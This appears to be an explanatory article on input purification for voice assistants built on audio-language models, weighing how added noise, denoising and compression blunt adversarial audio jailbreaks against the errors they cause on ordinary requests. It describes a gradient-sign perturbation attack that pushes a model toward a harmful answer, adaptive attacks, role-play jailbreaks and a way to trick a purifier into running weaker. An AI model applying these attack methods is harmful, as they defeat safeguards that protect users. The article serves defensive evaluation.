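# What purifying audio inputs costs voice assistants on ordinary tasks

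## How input purification works and how its cost is measured

Input purification is a defence for voice assistants in which software alters every incoming recording before it reaches the model. These assistants run on audio-language models, which take in sound through an audio encoder instead of reading only a transcript. The model therefore receives tone of voice, music and background noise along with the words, as well as anything an attacker has mixed into the recording. A faint, carefully computed noise can make the model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. Adding random noise, removing noise or compressing the sound often stops the attack from working. But nearly all the recordings altered this way are ordinary requests, such as setting a timer or naming a song. The loss in quality or speed on these harmless inputs is the benign-task cost of the defence.

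### From microphone to answer

The phone or smart speaker alters the sound first. Its software suppresses background noise and subtracts the echo of whatever the device is playing. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, Fela and Mowlaee (2026) mixed loudspeaker sound at least as loud as the person speaking into 2,974 recorded commands. The speech recogniser transcribed the loudspeaker sound instead of the person's speech, and a language model that sorted the transcripts by intent gave 84% of the commands a different intent from their clean versions. An echo canceller reduced that to 40%.

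Next, a codec such as Opus compresses the sound to send it over the network, which discards some detail. The purifier normally runs after this, on the operator's server. It works on the waveform, the list of pressure readings that makes up a digital recording.

Software then turns the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy each band of pitch holds at each moment. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), a report on a model from the Korean company Naver, describes a typical setup: 16,000 readings a second, a 25-millisecond slice every 10 milliseconds, and 128 bands spaced roughly as the ear spaces pitch. The audio encoder, a neural network trained on large amounts of sound, condenses those hundred slices a second into far fewer vectors. Naver's encoder produces 25 a second. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni produces 12.5, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), and its successor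 produces 6.25, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). Each of the successor's vectors covers 160 milliseconds of sound, roughly a syllable.

The language model comes last. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model receives the sound vectors joined end to end with the vectors for any text prompt, then predicts its answer token by token from the combined sequence. No stage needs a transcript, so a change to the waveform can reach the language model whether an attacker or a purifier made it. Laboratory measurements of purification tend to feed good recordings straight to the purifier, so they leave out whatever the device and the codec would already have removed from the audio.

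### Acoustic attacks and why they break

An acoustic attack leaves the words of a request alone and changes the sound. Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, showed how little change it takes. Their attacker has full access to the model, a recording $x$ of a harmful question, and a wanted answer $y$ that begins along the lines of "Sure, here is how to rob a bank". A loss $L$ measures how far the model's actual answer $F(x)$ is from $y$. The attacker computes, for each reading in the waveform, whether nudging it up or down would shrink that loss, moves every reading a tiny step $\alpha$ in the better direction, and repeats up to a hundred times:

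$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(F(x_i), y)\big)$$

On four models, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that obtain a harmful answer) was between 93% and 97%. The crafted sound added to the speech had less than a millionth of the speech's power. Random noise, even when much louder than the crafted sound, never exceeded a 7.3% success rate on the same models. The attack's success depends on the exact pattern of the added sound and hardly at all on its loudness.

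Random noise can disrupt an adversarial perturbation. When Peri and colleagues added noise to the attacked recordings, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to between 3% and 8% at the quietest setting they tried, and to about 2% or less at a louder one. They explain this as noise "drowning out" the perturbation. But the quietest noise was only slightly louder than the perturbation, which suggests that noise disrupts the pattern well before it is loud enough to mask it. Earlier defences for speech recognisers relied on the same fragility. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) describes rounding every amplitude reading to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, because a perturbation much smaller than the step may not survive the rounding.

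Purification has no obvious purchase on persuasion. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, wrapped spoken harmful requests in fiction or role-play and succeeded 37.6% of the time across ten undefended models. A purifier that does its job well passes such a request on with every word intact. (Their survey files crafted noise under "signal" attacks and keeps "acoustic" for accent, emotion and speaking style, so its labels do not match the usage here.)

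The other difficulty is the adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows which purification method is in use. Peri and colleagues' adaptive attacker still succeeded 68% of the time against one model defended with fairly strong noise, but needed a perturbation about 50 decibels louder. An operator worried about such an attacker has a reason to purify more strongly, and the stronger setting applies to everyone's recordings.

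### Three families of purifier

Purification strength is the setting that fixes how much a purifier alters the recording. For purifiers that add noise, it is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the noise, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\sum_i n_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ are the readings of the speech and $n_i$ are the readings of the noise. At 30 decibels the speech has a thousand times the power of the noise, at 10 decibels it has ten times the power, and at 0 the two are equal. A lower number means a noisier recording and so a stronger purifier. Peri and colleagues tried settings from 60 down to 24 decibels.

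A second family removes noise. A denoiser estimates which parts of the sound are noise and turns them down. In *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Zhang (2026) control its strength with an exponent, replacing the factor $A$ by which the denoiser would multiply a cell of the spectrogram with $A^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ the cell keeps its loudness, at $\alpha = 1$ the denoiser has its full effect, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ a cell that it would have cut to a quarter drops only to a half. Diffusion purifiers also belong to this family, although they first add noise and then rebuild the speech from the noisy version. Their strength depends on how much noise they add. Operators usually fix that amount in advance, but *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) proposes choosing it for each recording.

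The third family compresses or filters the sound and rebuilds it from a coarser description. The strength setting is the bitrate for MP3 or Opus and the number of codebooks for a neural codec. The first codebook supplies the nearest match from a fixed list of patterns, and each later one supplies a match for the remaining error, so fewer codebooks mean stronger purification. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) varied the number from 2 to 32 in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*.

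These scales can't be converted directly into one another, so the only way to find out how many codebooks match 30 decibels of noise is to measure how each affects attacks and ordinary requests.

### The cost as a difference

Security tests do not measure how much purification harms performance on ordinary tasks, and they can hide that harm. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) found that a denoiser cut the attack success rate on Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio from about 80% to under 1%. They scored answers by searching for signs of compliance, and they note that this method may count a meaningless answer as safe. A purifier that made every request unintelligible could therefore score very well, so they tested harmless inputs separately.

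For a purifier $P$ at strength $s$, a model $f$, a set of harmless recordings $D$ and some measure of error $E$, the benign-task cost is

$$C(s) = E\big(f, P_s(D)\big) - E\big(f, D\big)$$

with the sign reversed for scores where higher is better. For speed, $E$ is simply the time taken. The model and the recordings have to be the same on both sides. Feng and colleagues' refusal figures show why the subtraction matters: with a guard model screening the inputs, ten audio-language models refused 30.7% of harmless requests, which looks dreadful until one learns that they refused 17.1% with no defence at all. The guard's own cost was 13.6 percentage points.

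Some measures record how much a model's answers change but not whether they get worse. Jin and colleagues, for instance, limit how far their defence may shift the model's output on harmless inputs. Fela and Mowlaee began with a measure of this kind, then separated the changes by type. Background noise at 10 decibels changed the intent assigned to 13.5% of their commands. About 6% went from right to wrong, 2% from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong intent to another.

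### Word error rate

The commonest error measure for speech is the word error rate (WER). It compares a transcript with the words actually spoken and counts substitutions $S$, deletions $D$ and insertions $I$ against the number of spoken words $N$:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If someone says "set an alarm for seven tomorrow" and the transcript reads "set the alarm seven tomorrow morning", one word is wrong ("the"), one is missing ("for") and one is extra ("morning"). The word error rate (WER) is therefore 3/6, or 50%, though the alarm would still ring at the right time. If the transcript's only error were "eleven" for "seven", the WER would be only 17%, but the alarm would be set for the wrong time.

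WER can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain any number of extra words. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) report a clip on which the recogniser Whisper repeated itself so much that its WER reached 2,161%. A few such clips can dominate an average, so de Oliveira and colleagues cap each clip's WER at 100%. The average also depends on how it is calculated. Huo and colleagues pool the words from all clips, whereas Fela and Mowlaee average the WERs of individual clips, which gives a two-word command as much weight as a long sentence.

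Word error rate (WER) depends heavily on the choice of recogniser. On the same noisy recordings, de Oliveira and colleagues measured a word accuracy (100% minus WER) of 58% for one recogniser and 95% for another, while human listeners scored 86%. Including punctuation in the comparison lowered the scores of recognisers that don't produce any by about 10 points. WERs from different papers are therefore hardly comparable, and it is much safer to compare results within one paper. It also helps if the transcript comes from the audio-language model itself, as in Djanibekov and colleagues' tests of Qwen2-Audio, since a separate recogniser may make different errors.

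### Answers scored by a judge

WER cannot measure how well a model answers a question about a melody, so researchers have a second language model grade answers to open questions. A common test of this kind is the Chat part of *AIR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which has about 2,000 questions, with 800 on speech and 400 each on environmental sound, music and mixtures. The judge, GPT-4, cannot hear the recordings. It reads a text description of each one and a reference answer that GPT-4 wrote earlier, then scores the model's answer from 1 to 10 for usefulness, relevance, accuracy and comprehensiveness. It grades every answer twice, swapping the order of the answer and the reference, because the order affects the score. When three people compared pairs of answers to 200 of the questions, their preferences matched the judge's more than 70% of the time. That is decent agreement, but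 small differences in score are still noisy.

The judge can also mark down short answers even when they are correct, as examples in *Competitive Audio-Language Models with Data-Efficient Single-Stage Training on Public Data* (2025) show. Unless purification makes the answers shorter, this bias should largely cancel out in a purification test, because the same model answers both the original and the purified audio.

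The averaging is a bigger problem. Djanibekov and colleagues' denoiser lowered Qwen2-Audio's score from 6.77 to 6.28. If the four categories count equally, that half-point drop could be a slight loss on everything or a two-point drop on music alone. The speech questions also depend mostly on the words. GPT-4, working from a plain transcript, outscored every audio-language model that Yang and colleagues tested on them, so a purifier could remove much of the emotion from voices without changing this score much.

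### Why sound quality is a poor substitute

Two older measures, PESQ and STOI, compare the processed recording with a clean one and need no transcript or judge. *NasoVoce* (2026), a paper on a nose-mounted microphone, briefly defines both. PESQ uses a model of human hearing to predict how good a listener would find the sound. STOI estimates how intelligible it is from the rise and fall of loudness in separate frequency bands. Engineers developed both to evaluate speech communication, where a person is listening at the other end, but nobody listens to purified audio. *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020) accepts that such scores are useful during development but calls recognition experiments "indispensable" for a definite verdict.

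Prescott and colleagues' figures, from a thousand clips of read English and a small version of Whisper, show the scores failing in both directions:

| Sound added to the clip | PESQ | STOI | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.64 | 1.00 | 5.3% |
| Faint random noise | 4.30 | 0.999 | 5.2% |
| Faint crafted noise | 4.12 | 0.997 | 38.5% |
| Random noise 20 times larger | 1.63 | 0.962 | 6.1% |

The two faint noises get nearly the same PESQ and STOI scores, yet one is harmless and the other ruins the transcript. The heavy random noise gets a very poor PESQ score but adds fewer than one error per hundred words.

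PESQ also doesn't identify which individual clips will go wrong. Among clips that had all gone through the same processing, Fela and Mowlaee found that the correlation between PESQ and whether the assigned intent changed was at most 0.26 in absolute value. A denoiser can even raise PESQ while making speech harder to transcribe. Of the five denoisers that de Oliveira and colleagues compared, the one with the best automatic quality rating produced the speech that human listeners transcribed least accurately.

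### Absolute and relative changes

Djanibekov and colleagues' denoiser raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate (WER) from 2.64% to 3.40% on the easier part of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English, and from 5.25% to 6.80% on the harder part. The absolute increase was about twice as large on the harder part (1.55 percentage points, compared with 0.76), but the relative increase was just under 30% on both. Both measures are correct, so a writer can choose the one that makes the purifier's effect look smaller or larger.

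Absolute and relative increases in WER diverge more when the starting error rates are further apart. Whisper had a WER of 50.7% on the clean versions of Fela and Mowlaee's hard-to-transcribe commands and 53.1% with background noise. That increase of 2.4 points is three times what the denoiser added on easy speech, but a relative rise of only 5%. The absolute figure is closer to what users experience, since 0.76 points means one more wrong word in every 130 or so, and 1.55 points means one in every 65. The relative figure is useful for guessing how a purifier will behave on harder speech than anyone has tested, though two parts of one collection of read English are weak evidence for such a guess.

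## Adding noise: effects on transcription and answers

Adding random noise is the simplest way to purify a recording. It needs no trained model and takes almost no time. Peri and colleagues took the method from earlier work on speech recognisers, applied it to audio-language models, and concluded that it barely affected ordinary answers. A year later, Djanibekov and colleagues tried it on Qwen2-Audio and got transcripts with up to eleven times as many errors. Much of the disagreement comes from how loud they made the noise.

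### Setting the noise level

White noise has the same average power at every frequency. To make it, the purifier draws one random number for each reading in the waveform, usually from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero. It then scales these numbers to the wanted loudness and adds them to the speech. Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, multiply the noise $n$ by a factor $c$ that gives the recording $x$ a target SNR of $s$ decibels. The noisy recording $y$ is then

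$$y = x + c\,n, \qquad c = 10^{-s/20} \cdot \frac{r_x}{r_n}$$

Here $r_x$ and $r_n$ are the root-mean-square (RMS) amplitudes of the recording and the noise, found by squaring the readings, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The fraction alone would make the noise as strong as the speech, and the power of ten then reduces it. Suppose the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.1, on a scale where the largest possible reading is 1. At 30 decibels the purifier divides by 31.6, so the noise has an RMS amplitude of about 0.003. At 14 decibels the noise has an RMS amplitude of 0.02.

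The formula treats everything in the recording as speech, including pauses and background noise. Pauses lower the average power, so a clip that is half silence gets noise 3 decibels quieter than the same words spoken without a break. The purifier's noise also adds to any background noise already in the recording. Adding noise at an SNR of 15 decibels leaves a studio recording at 15, but it lowers a kitchen recording that already has an SNR of 15 decibels to about 12.

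### Why the attack breaks before the speech does

Peri and colleagues chose this defence because they expected random noise to affect the audio encoder less than a crafted perturbation does. A rough calculation shows why. Let $g_i$ be the change in the attacker's loss per unit change in reading $i$. A crafted perturbation of size $\epsilon$ moves every reading in the direction that helps the attacker, so the effects add up to $\epsilon \sum |g_i|$. Random noise of typical size $\sigma$ moves about half the readings in the opposite direction, so most of the effects cancel, leaving about $\sigma \sqrt{\sum g_i^2}$. If the $g_i$ are all of similar size, the noise has to be $\sqrt{N}$ times larger than the perturbation to shift the loss equally far, where $N$ is the number of readings. For three seconds of sound at 16,000 readings a second, that factor is about 220, or 47 decibels. Random noise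 therefore seldom produces a harmful answer, and it can be fairly loud before it changes the meaning of a sentence.

The calculation doesn't explain why faint noise stops an attack, since the noise leaves the attacker's perturbation in place. Part of the reason is probably that the $g_i$ depend on the waveform. In a deep network, a slight change to the input can alter which direction is useful for each reading. The attack in this experiment was also easy to disrupt, because Peri and colleagues' attacker stopped as soon as the model first gave a harmful answer. The recordings had been altered only just enough to work, so a small disturbance could make them fail. Stopping an attacker who kept going would probably take louder noise.

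Peri and colleagues describe their method as a simplified form of randomised smoothing, in which a system runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. They use a single copy, which takes far less computation, but the answer then depends on one random draw of noise, so a borderline request may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

### Which speech sounds the noise masks first

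The power in speech is very unevenly distributed. Vowels are loud, with most of their energy below about 1,000 hertz, and the strongest vowel has several hundred times the power of the weakest consonant, the "th" in "thin". White noise in a recording sampled 16,000 times a second is spread evenly up to 8,000 hertz, so a band 100 hertz wide contains an eightieth of the noise power, 19 decibels below the total. Even when speech and noise have equal power overall, the main resonances of the vowels are much stronger than the noise at the same frequencies.

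White noise easily masks weak consonants. The hiss of "f" and "th" and the short bursts of "p", "t" and "k" carry little energy, and much of it is at high frequencies, where speech is faint but white noise is as strong as at any other frequency. The spectrogram makes this worse because its upper bands are wider than its lower ones, so each takes in more noise.

White noise first blurs the difference between consonants formed at different places in the mouth, such as the first sounds of "fin" and "thin" or "Pat" and "Kat". Vowels and sentence rhythm remain recognizable in louder noise. Context often makes up for a lost consonant, because few words other than "timer" fit in "set a timer for ten minutes". But nothing in "call Pat" rules out "call Kat". Errors in names and song titles probably increase at noise levels where the word error rate (WER) on ordinary prose is still low.

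### Peri and colleagues' hundred questions

To measure how adding noise affects ordinary use, Peri and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from a public set of written instructions, on subjects such as coding, logic and mathematics, and had a speech synthesiser read them aloud. They tested three of their own models, which combined the same audio encoder with different language models: Flan-T5, Mistral, and a version of Mistral that they had trained further on safe answers. Anthropic's language model Claude 2.1 labelled each answer as helpful or not.

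| Language model | Helpful, no noise | At 60 dB | At 30 dB | Drop at 30 dB (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 42 | 35 | 30 | 12 (−1 to 25) |
| Mistral | 79 | 70 | 71 | 8 (−4 to 20) |
| Mistral, safety-trained | 81 | 73 | 69 | 12 (0 to 24) |

The intervals in the last column come from the standard error of a difference between two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on 100 questions:

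$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{100} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{100}}$$

This comes to 6 or 7 percentage points for each model, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the drop.

Peri and colleagues write that the noise "does not significantly impact the helpfulness of our systems". That is nearly right in the narrow statistical sense, since two of the intervals include zero and the third only just excludes it. But by this calculation, a test on 100 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the true drop were about 17 points. Losing 12 helpful answers out of 81 would bother users a good deal, and a test this small can neither confirm nor rule out such a loss.

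Together, the results point to a real loss. Helpfulness fell for all three models at both noise levels. Their average fell from 67.3% to 56.7% at 30 decibels, a drop of 2.9 standard errors if the three results are independent. They aren't fully independent, because the models answered the same questions and two of them use versions of the same language model, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. But the formula also assumes that the clean and noisy runs used different questions, which usually overstates the error. On a test that pairs each question with itself, a drop of 12 helpful answers would be statistically significant if no more than 37 questions in total changed label, but that number can't be worked out from the published totals.

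Elsewhere in the same work, Peri and colleagues report a loss of up to 15% for models that were helpful to begin with. That matches the 12 answers lost out of 81 and describes the loss much better than "not significantly". Flan-T5, the weakest of the three models, lost 29% of its helpful answers.

At 60 decibels, the noise has a millionth of the speech's power, which is less than the hiss in almost any real recording, yet helpfulness fell by 8 points on average. Raising the noise power a thousandfold, to 30 decibels, lowered it by less than 3 more points. If masking were the cause, the loss should grow with the noise. The models had learned to answer spoken questions from 150 hours of clean synthetic speech, so any departure from that sound may make their answers worse. Some of the drop could also be chance variation in the answers or in Claude's labels. Running the clean questions twice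 would help to distinguish these explanations. The figures support a drop of roughly ten points but show little about how it depends on purification strength.

### Louder noise on Qwen2-Audio

Djanibekov and colleagues set the noise by amplitude instead of SNR, at 5/255, 15/255 and 25/255. The notation comes from attacks on images, where brightness has 256 levels. On a waveform, it is a fraction of the maximum amplitude, so 5/255 means about 0.02. Qwen2-Audio transcribed both parts of LibriSpeech and answered a tenth of the AIR-Bench questions, which would be about 200 from the Chat part.

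| Noise | WER, easier speech | WER, harder speech | AIR-Bench Chat (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| 5/255 | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| 15/255 | 15.56% | 40.64% | 5.47 |
| 25/255 | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |

Even the mildest noise did far more damage to the harder recordings, adding 16 errors per hundred words there and 4.6 on the easier part. An operator who tested only easy speech and scaled up the result would have underestimated the errors on harder speech. Errors on the easier part rose 2.7-fold, and the same increase would have put the word error rate on the harder part at about 14%, but it was 21%. Scaling up would have worked for the denoiser in the same study, which raised both error rates by just under 30%.

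This gap is to be expected, because LibriSpeech sorts speakers by how well an earlier recogniser transcribed them, so the harder part contains voices and recording conditions that are difficult to transcribe even without a purifier. If a model only just recognises a word in the original recording, slight masking is enough to make it miss the word. The purifier's noise also adds to any background noise already in the recording. Some of the gap may come from adding noise at a fixed amplitude, which gives quiet recordings a lower SNR than loud ones. Scaling the noise to each recording's loudness would remove this cause but not the others.

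An operator should pay more attention to the harder column, because people talk to voice assistants from across the room and in many accents, and very few sound like a narrator reading an audiobook into a good microphone. Adding noise would do the most harm to the users whom the assistant already misunderstands most often.

The AIR-Bench Chat score drops by 0.81 at the mildest setting, more than half of its total fall. Between 5/255 and 25/255, it drops by only another 0.71, while the WER on easier speech nearly quadruples. If individual scores vary by about 2 points around the average, the difference between two averages of 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.2. In that case, the first drop is well beyond chance, but the last one, of 0.22, could be due to chance.

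The score also seems to have a high floor. Djanibekov and colleagues tested another defence, which adds a constant to the output of the most noise-sensitive 0.1% of neurons in the audio encoder. It raised the WER to 86% on the easier speech, but the AIR-Bench Chat score was 5.97, almost the same as with the mildest noise. The model may still have processed some of the speech correctly and only failed to transcribe it. Even so, a score near 6 is poor evidence that a purifier has preserved the quality of the answers.

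Testing on synthetic speech can also make purification look less harmful than it is. Djanibekov and colleagues added noise at 25/255 to synthesised requests and transcribed them with Whisper, the source of Qwen2-Audio's encoder. The WER ranged from 0.3% to 4.0% depending on the topic of the request. Doubling the noise amplitude raised it to between 6% and 21%. The comparison with the LibriSpeech test isn't exact, because the recogniser and sentences differ, but synthetic voices are clear and steady, so a purifier tested only on them may seem to do almost no harm. Peri and colleagues' hundred questions were also synthetic.

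### Converting amplitude to SNR

The two studies can be compared once their noise levels are on the same scale. The SNR in decibels is $20 \log_{10}(r/\sigma)$ for speech with RMS amplitude $r$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $r = 0.1$, a plausible value for speech recorded at a comfortable level, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5/255 gives an SNR of $20 \log_{10}(0.1/0.0196)$, or about 14 decibels. A standard deviation of 25/255 gives an SNR of almost exactly 0 decibels.

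The SNR also depends on how the noise is distributed. Djanibekov and colleagues call it white noise in their test of harmless inputs, but in a separate test on harmful requests they describe their random noise as uniformly distributed. If the values are spread evenly between $-5/255$ and $5/255$, their standard deviation is $5/255$ divided by $\sqrt{3}$, and the SNR is 4.8 decibels higher than it would be with a standard deviation of $5/255$. The speaker's loudness has a larger effect, since halving the amplitude of the speech lowers the SNR by 6 decibels.

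| Noise amplitude | Gaussian, speech at 0.1 | Uniform, speech at 0.1 | Gaussian, speech at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 14.2 dB | 18.9 dB | 8.1 dB |
| 15/255 | 4.6 dB | 9.4 dB | −1.4 dB |
| 25/255 | 0.2 dB | 4.9 dB | −5.8 dB |

In amplitude terms, Peri and colleagues' 30 decibels is about 0.8/255, and their strongest setting, 24 decibels, is about 1.6/255. Djanibekov and colleagues' mildest noise therefore has about 40 times the power of the loudest noise for which Peri and colleagues measured helpfulness, or 13 times if it is uniformly distributed. Their strongest noise has nearly 1,000 times the power, or about 320 times if uniformly distributed.

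The studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because one found a modest and uncertain loss from faint noise and the other found a large loss from loud noise. The models and tasks also differed, so noise strength doesn't fully explain the difference. Neither study measured ordinary tasks between 30 decibels and the high teens, where an operator might hope to find a compromise. Peri and colleagues didn't measure WER, so their helpfulness figures can't show whether faint noise was already causing transcription errors.

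### Noise tolerance in newer models

Qwen2-Audio dates from 2024 and copes badly with noise by later standards. *AHELM* (2025), a broad comparison of audio-language models, includes transcription of speech with environmental noise. Qwen2-Audio's WER was 39.9%, compared with 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni, a later model from the same company, and 3.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A December 2024 preview of GPT-4o Audio had 45.1%. These are error rates in noise, not increases over clean speech, so they aren't benign-task costs. Some of the highest may also come from models that replied to the speaker instead of transcribing. Still, the fourfold difference between the two Qwen models suggests that Djanibekov and colleagues' figures overstate the cost for a current system.

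Tests with white noise suggest the same. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) added Gaussian noise to whole recordings at five levels from 20 down to −20 decibels. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5 kept their accuracy down to 0 decibels and then lost it quickly. On recordings that were almost pure noise, Audio Flamingo 3 sometimes described sounds that weren't there. *MMSU* (2025), a test of spoken language understanding, added noise at half the amplitude of the speech and then at the full amplitude (roughly 6 and 0 decibels). Every model lost only a little accuracy, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni were the steadiest.

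*AudioJudge* (2025) used GPT-4o-Audio to compare spoken answers and checked whether white noise changed the model's verdicts. At 1 decibel, 73% to 93% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the kind of verdict. That is well above the 33% expected if the noise had destroyed the recordings, but some of the unchanged verdicts may have been wrong.

On these results, noise at 14 decibels looks harmless for a newer model, but *MMSU* may understate the harm because its questions are multiple-choice. The options show what to listen for, and a model that missed a word can often still choose correctly or guess. An ordinary request, such as asking an assistant to call a friend, doesn't come with four options.

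Open questions are a better guide. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TELEVAL*, played spoken questions in Chinese to twelve models under eleven kinds of distortion and accepted an answer only if it contained the right fact. They added white noise at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 down to −5 decibels. Noise at low ratios did more damage than any other distortion they tested. Milder distortion generally caused a gradual decline, though a few models scored better than on clean speech. Li and colleagues suggest that slight distortion may barely change what the language model receives. Each condition had only 300 questions, so a gain or loss of a few points could be chance.

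Accuracy on clean speech is also a poor predictor of noise tolerance. When Li and colleagues averaged results over the harshest conditions, GPT-4o Audio answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, behind six openly available models, although it had led on general knowledge. Mimo-Audio-Instruct did best, with 57.0%.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar reversal with babble, the sound of many people talking at once. On clean speech, Gemini judged whether a sentence was positive or negative with 90.4% accuracy, 2 points better than a system that transcribed the speech with Whisper and passed the text to a language model. With babble as strong as the speech, Gemini fell to 80.2% and was 5.6 points behind. Babble occupies the same frequencies as the speaker's voice, so white noise of equal power would probably do less harm. Operators should compare models on purified recordings,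 since the best model without purification may not be the best with it.

Training can recover some of the loss. *EchoDistill* (2026) teaches a model to respond to noisy audio as it does to the clean version. In a test on Qwen2.5-Omni, this closed 21% of the accuracy gap between clean and noisy recordings without making the model worse on clean ones. Two comparison methods that also trained on noisy audio did 2.6 and 2.9 points worse, so exposure to noise was not enough by itself. The severe noise in these experiments, at −10 decibels in one set of tests, was far louder than a purifier would add. An operator knows exactly what noise its purifier will add and can train the model on it, but whether this would recover more than a fifth of the loss at 15 or 20 decibels is an open question.

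### One setting, many recordings

An average WER doesn't show how unevenly noise affects individual requests. Javadi and colleagues paired sentences from LibriSpeech with background sounds and searched for the lowest SNR at which Qwen2-Audio still had a WER of 10% or less. This threshold varied widely from one pair to the next, even within a single type of background. They then tried to sort recordings by SNR alone into four groups, from perfectly transcribed to a WER above 30%. Even with the exact SNR, they were right only 65% of the time.

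These experiments used environmental noise and music, which vary more than white noise does, so a purifier's effects might be somewhat more uniform. But Javadi and colleagues left out recordings that the model already transcribed poorly, which noise would probably hurt most. A purifier set to a single SNR will probably leave many requests unaffected and ruin a few.

The model can't be relied on to notice its transcription errors. When Javadi and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio whether its transcript of a degraded recording would be perfect, it usually answered yes, even when the transcript had many errors. A user whose question is misheard then gets a confident answer to a different question.

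The audio encoder's vectors hold better information. Javadi and colleagues trained a small classifier on them that put 82.6% of recordings in the right group and used about a millionth of the encoder's computation. An operator could run such a classifier after purification and ask the user to try again when the noise has done too much damage. This would rarely make someone repeat a clear request, because the classifier recognised 99.5% of the recordings that the model could transcribe perfectly.

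Retrying the same recording with less added noise would let an attacker get weaker purification by submitting a deliberately bad recording. Asking the user to repeat the request avoids this, but the delay would mostly affect people whose speech the assistant already has difficulty recognizing.

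## Removing noise: effects on transcription

A denoiser should weaken a faint crafted perturbation along with the hiss and hum. But current speech recognisers tend to make more errors on denoised speech than on the noisy original, even though the denoised version usually sounds cleaner to a person. They often lose some accuracy even when the recording had little noise in it. The loss ranges from less than one word in a hundred to nearly one in two, depending mostly on the denoiser and the noise it has to remove.

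### Masks and gates

Many denoisers work by turning down parts of the spectrogram. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, set out the steps for MetricGAN+, a widely used neural denoiser. A short-time Fourier transform cuts the waveform into brief overlapping slices and measures every frequency in each slice. The result for slice $n$ and frequency $k$ is a complex number $X[n,k]$. Its magnitude gives the strength of that frequency, and its phase gives the position of the wave in its cycle. From the magnitudes, a neural network $G$ computes a mask $M$, which has a value for every cell, normally between 0 and 1. The denoiser multiplies each magnitude by its mask value, then applies the inverse transform (ISTFT) with the original phases to get a waveform $\hat{s}$:

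$$M[n,k] = G\big(|X[n,k]|\big), \qquad \hat{s} = \mathrm{ISTFT}\big(M[n,k]\,|X[n,k]|\,e^{j\angle X[n,k]}\big)$$

A mask value of 1 leaves a cell unchanged, 0.1 cuts its amplitude to a tenth, and 0 silences it. No value can separate speech from noise within a single cell. If a faint "f" and some hiss fall in the same cell, a low value removes both and a high value keeps both. The rebuilt sound also uses the phases of the noisy mixture. Where the noise was stronger than the speech, the phase is mostly that of the noise, so the sound is distorted even if its loudness is exactly right.

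Spectral gating is a simpler method that needs no neural network. It estimates the usual noise level in each frequency band and turns the band down whenever the sound in it isn't clearly above that level. Djanibekov and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio with Noisereduce, a free spectral gating program written to clean up recordings of animal calls, as the denoiser. Loud vowels pass through the gate unchanged, but quiet consonants may fall below the threshold and disappear. Any perturbation underneath a loud vowel also passes through, but the gate still stopped nearly all of the attacks in those tests, probably because a perturbation stops working once part of its pattern is missing.

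Masks and gates can't add words to a recording, but they can delete speech sounds, and the recogniser may then turn what is left into a fluent sentence that nobody said. Fela and Mowlaee ran MetricGAN+ on voice commands mixed with background noise and transcribed the results with Whisper. "Recommend a movie for me" became "Thank you", and "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" became "This is a caption for Justin." Nothing in such a transcript would indicate to the assistant that it was wrong.

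### Denoisers that generate speech

A generative denoiser learns from clean recordings what speech sounds like, then generates new, clean speech that fits the noisy input. *AuraSE* (2026) sorts these systems into three families. The first predicts units of sound one after another, as a language model predicts words. The second fills in missing units over several passes. The third, which consists of diffusion and flow-matching models, gradually turns a noisy signal into speech. All three can produce fluent speech with the wrong words or a changed voice. In *PASE*, Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025) call these errors linguistic and acoustic hallucinations, and trace the wrong words to models that don't keep to valid sequences of speech sounds.

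*ArtiFree* (Chhaglani, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains why diffusion models are prone to this. A predictive denoiser, trained to minimise its average error, outputs roughly the average of all plausible clean versions, which is blurred when the input is unclear. A diffusion model instead picks one plausible version at random, which sounds natural but may be wrong. When Chhaglani and colleagues denoised the same clip several times, "culpable homicide" came out as "pulpable homicide" in one run and "copovel homecade" in another. As with added random noise, the same recording may therefore work on one attempt and fail on the next.

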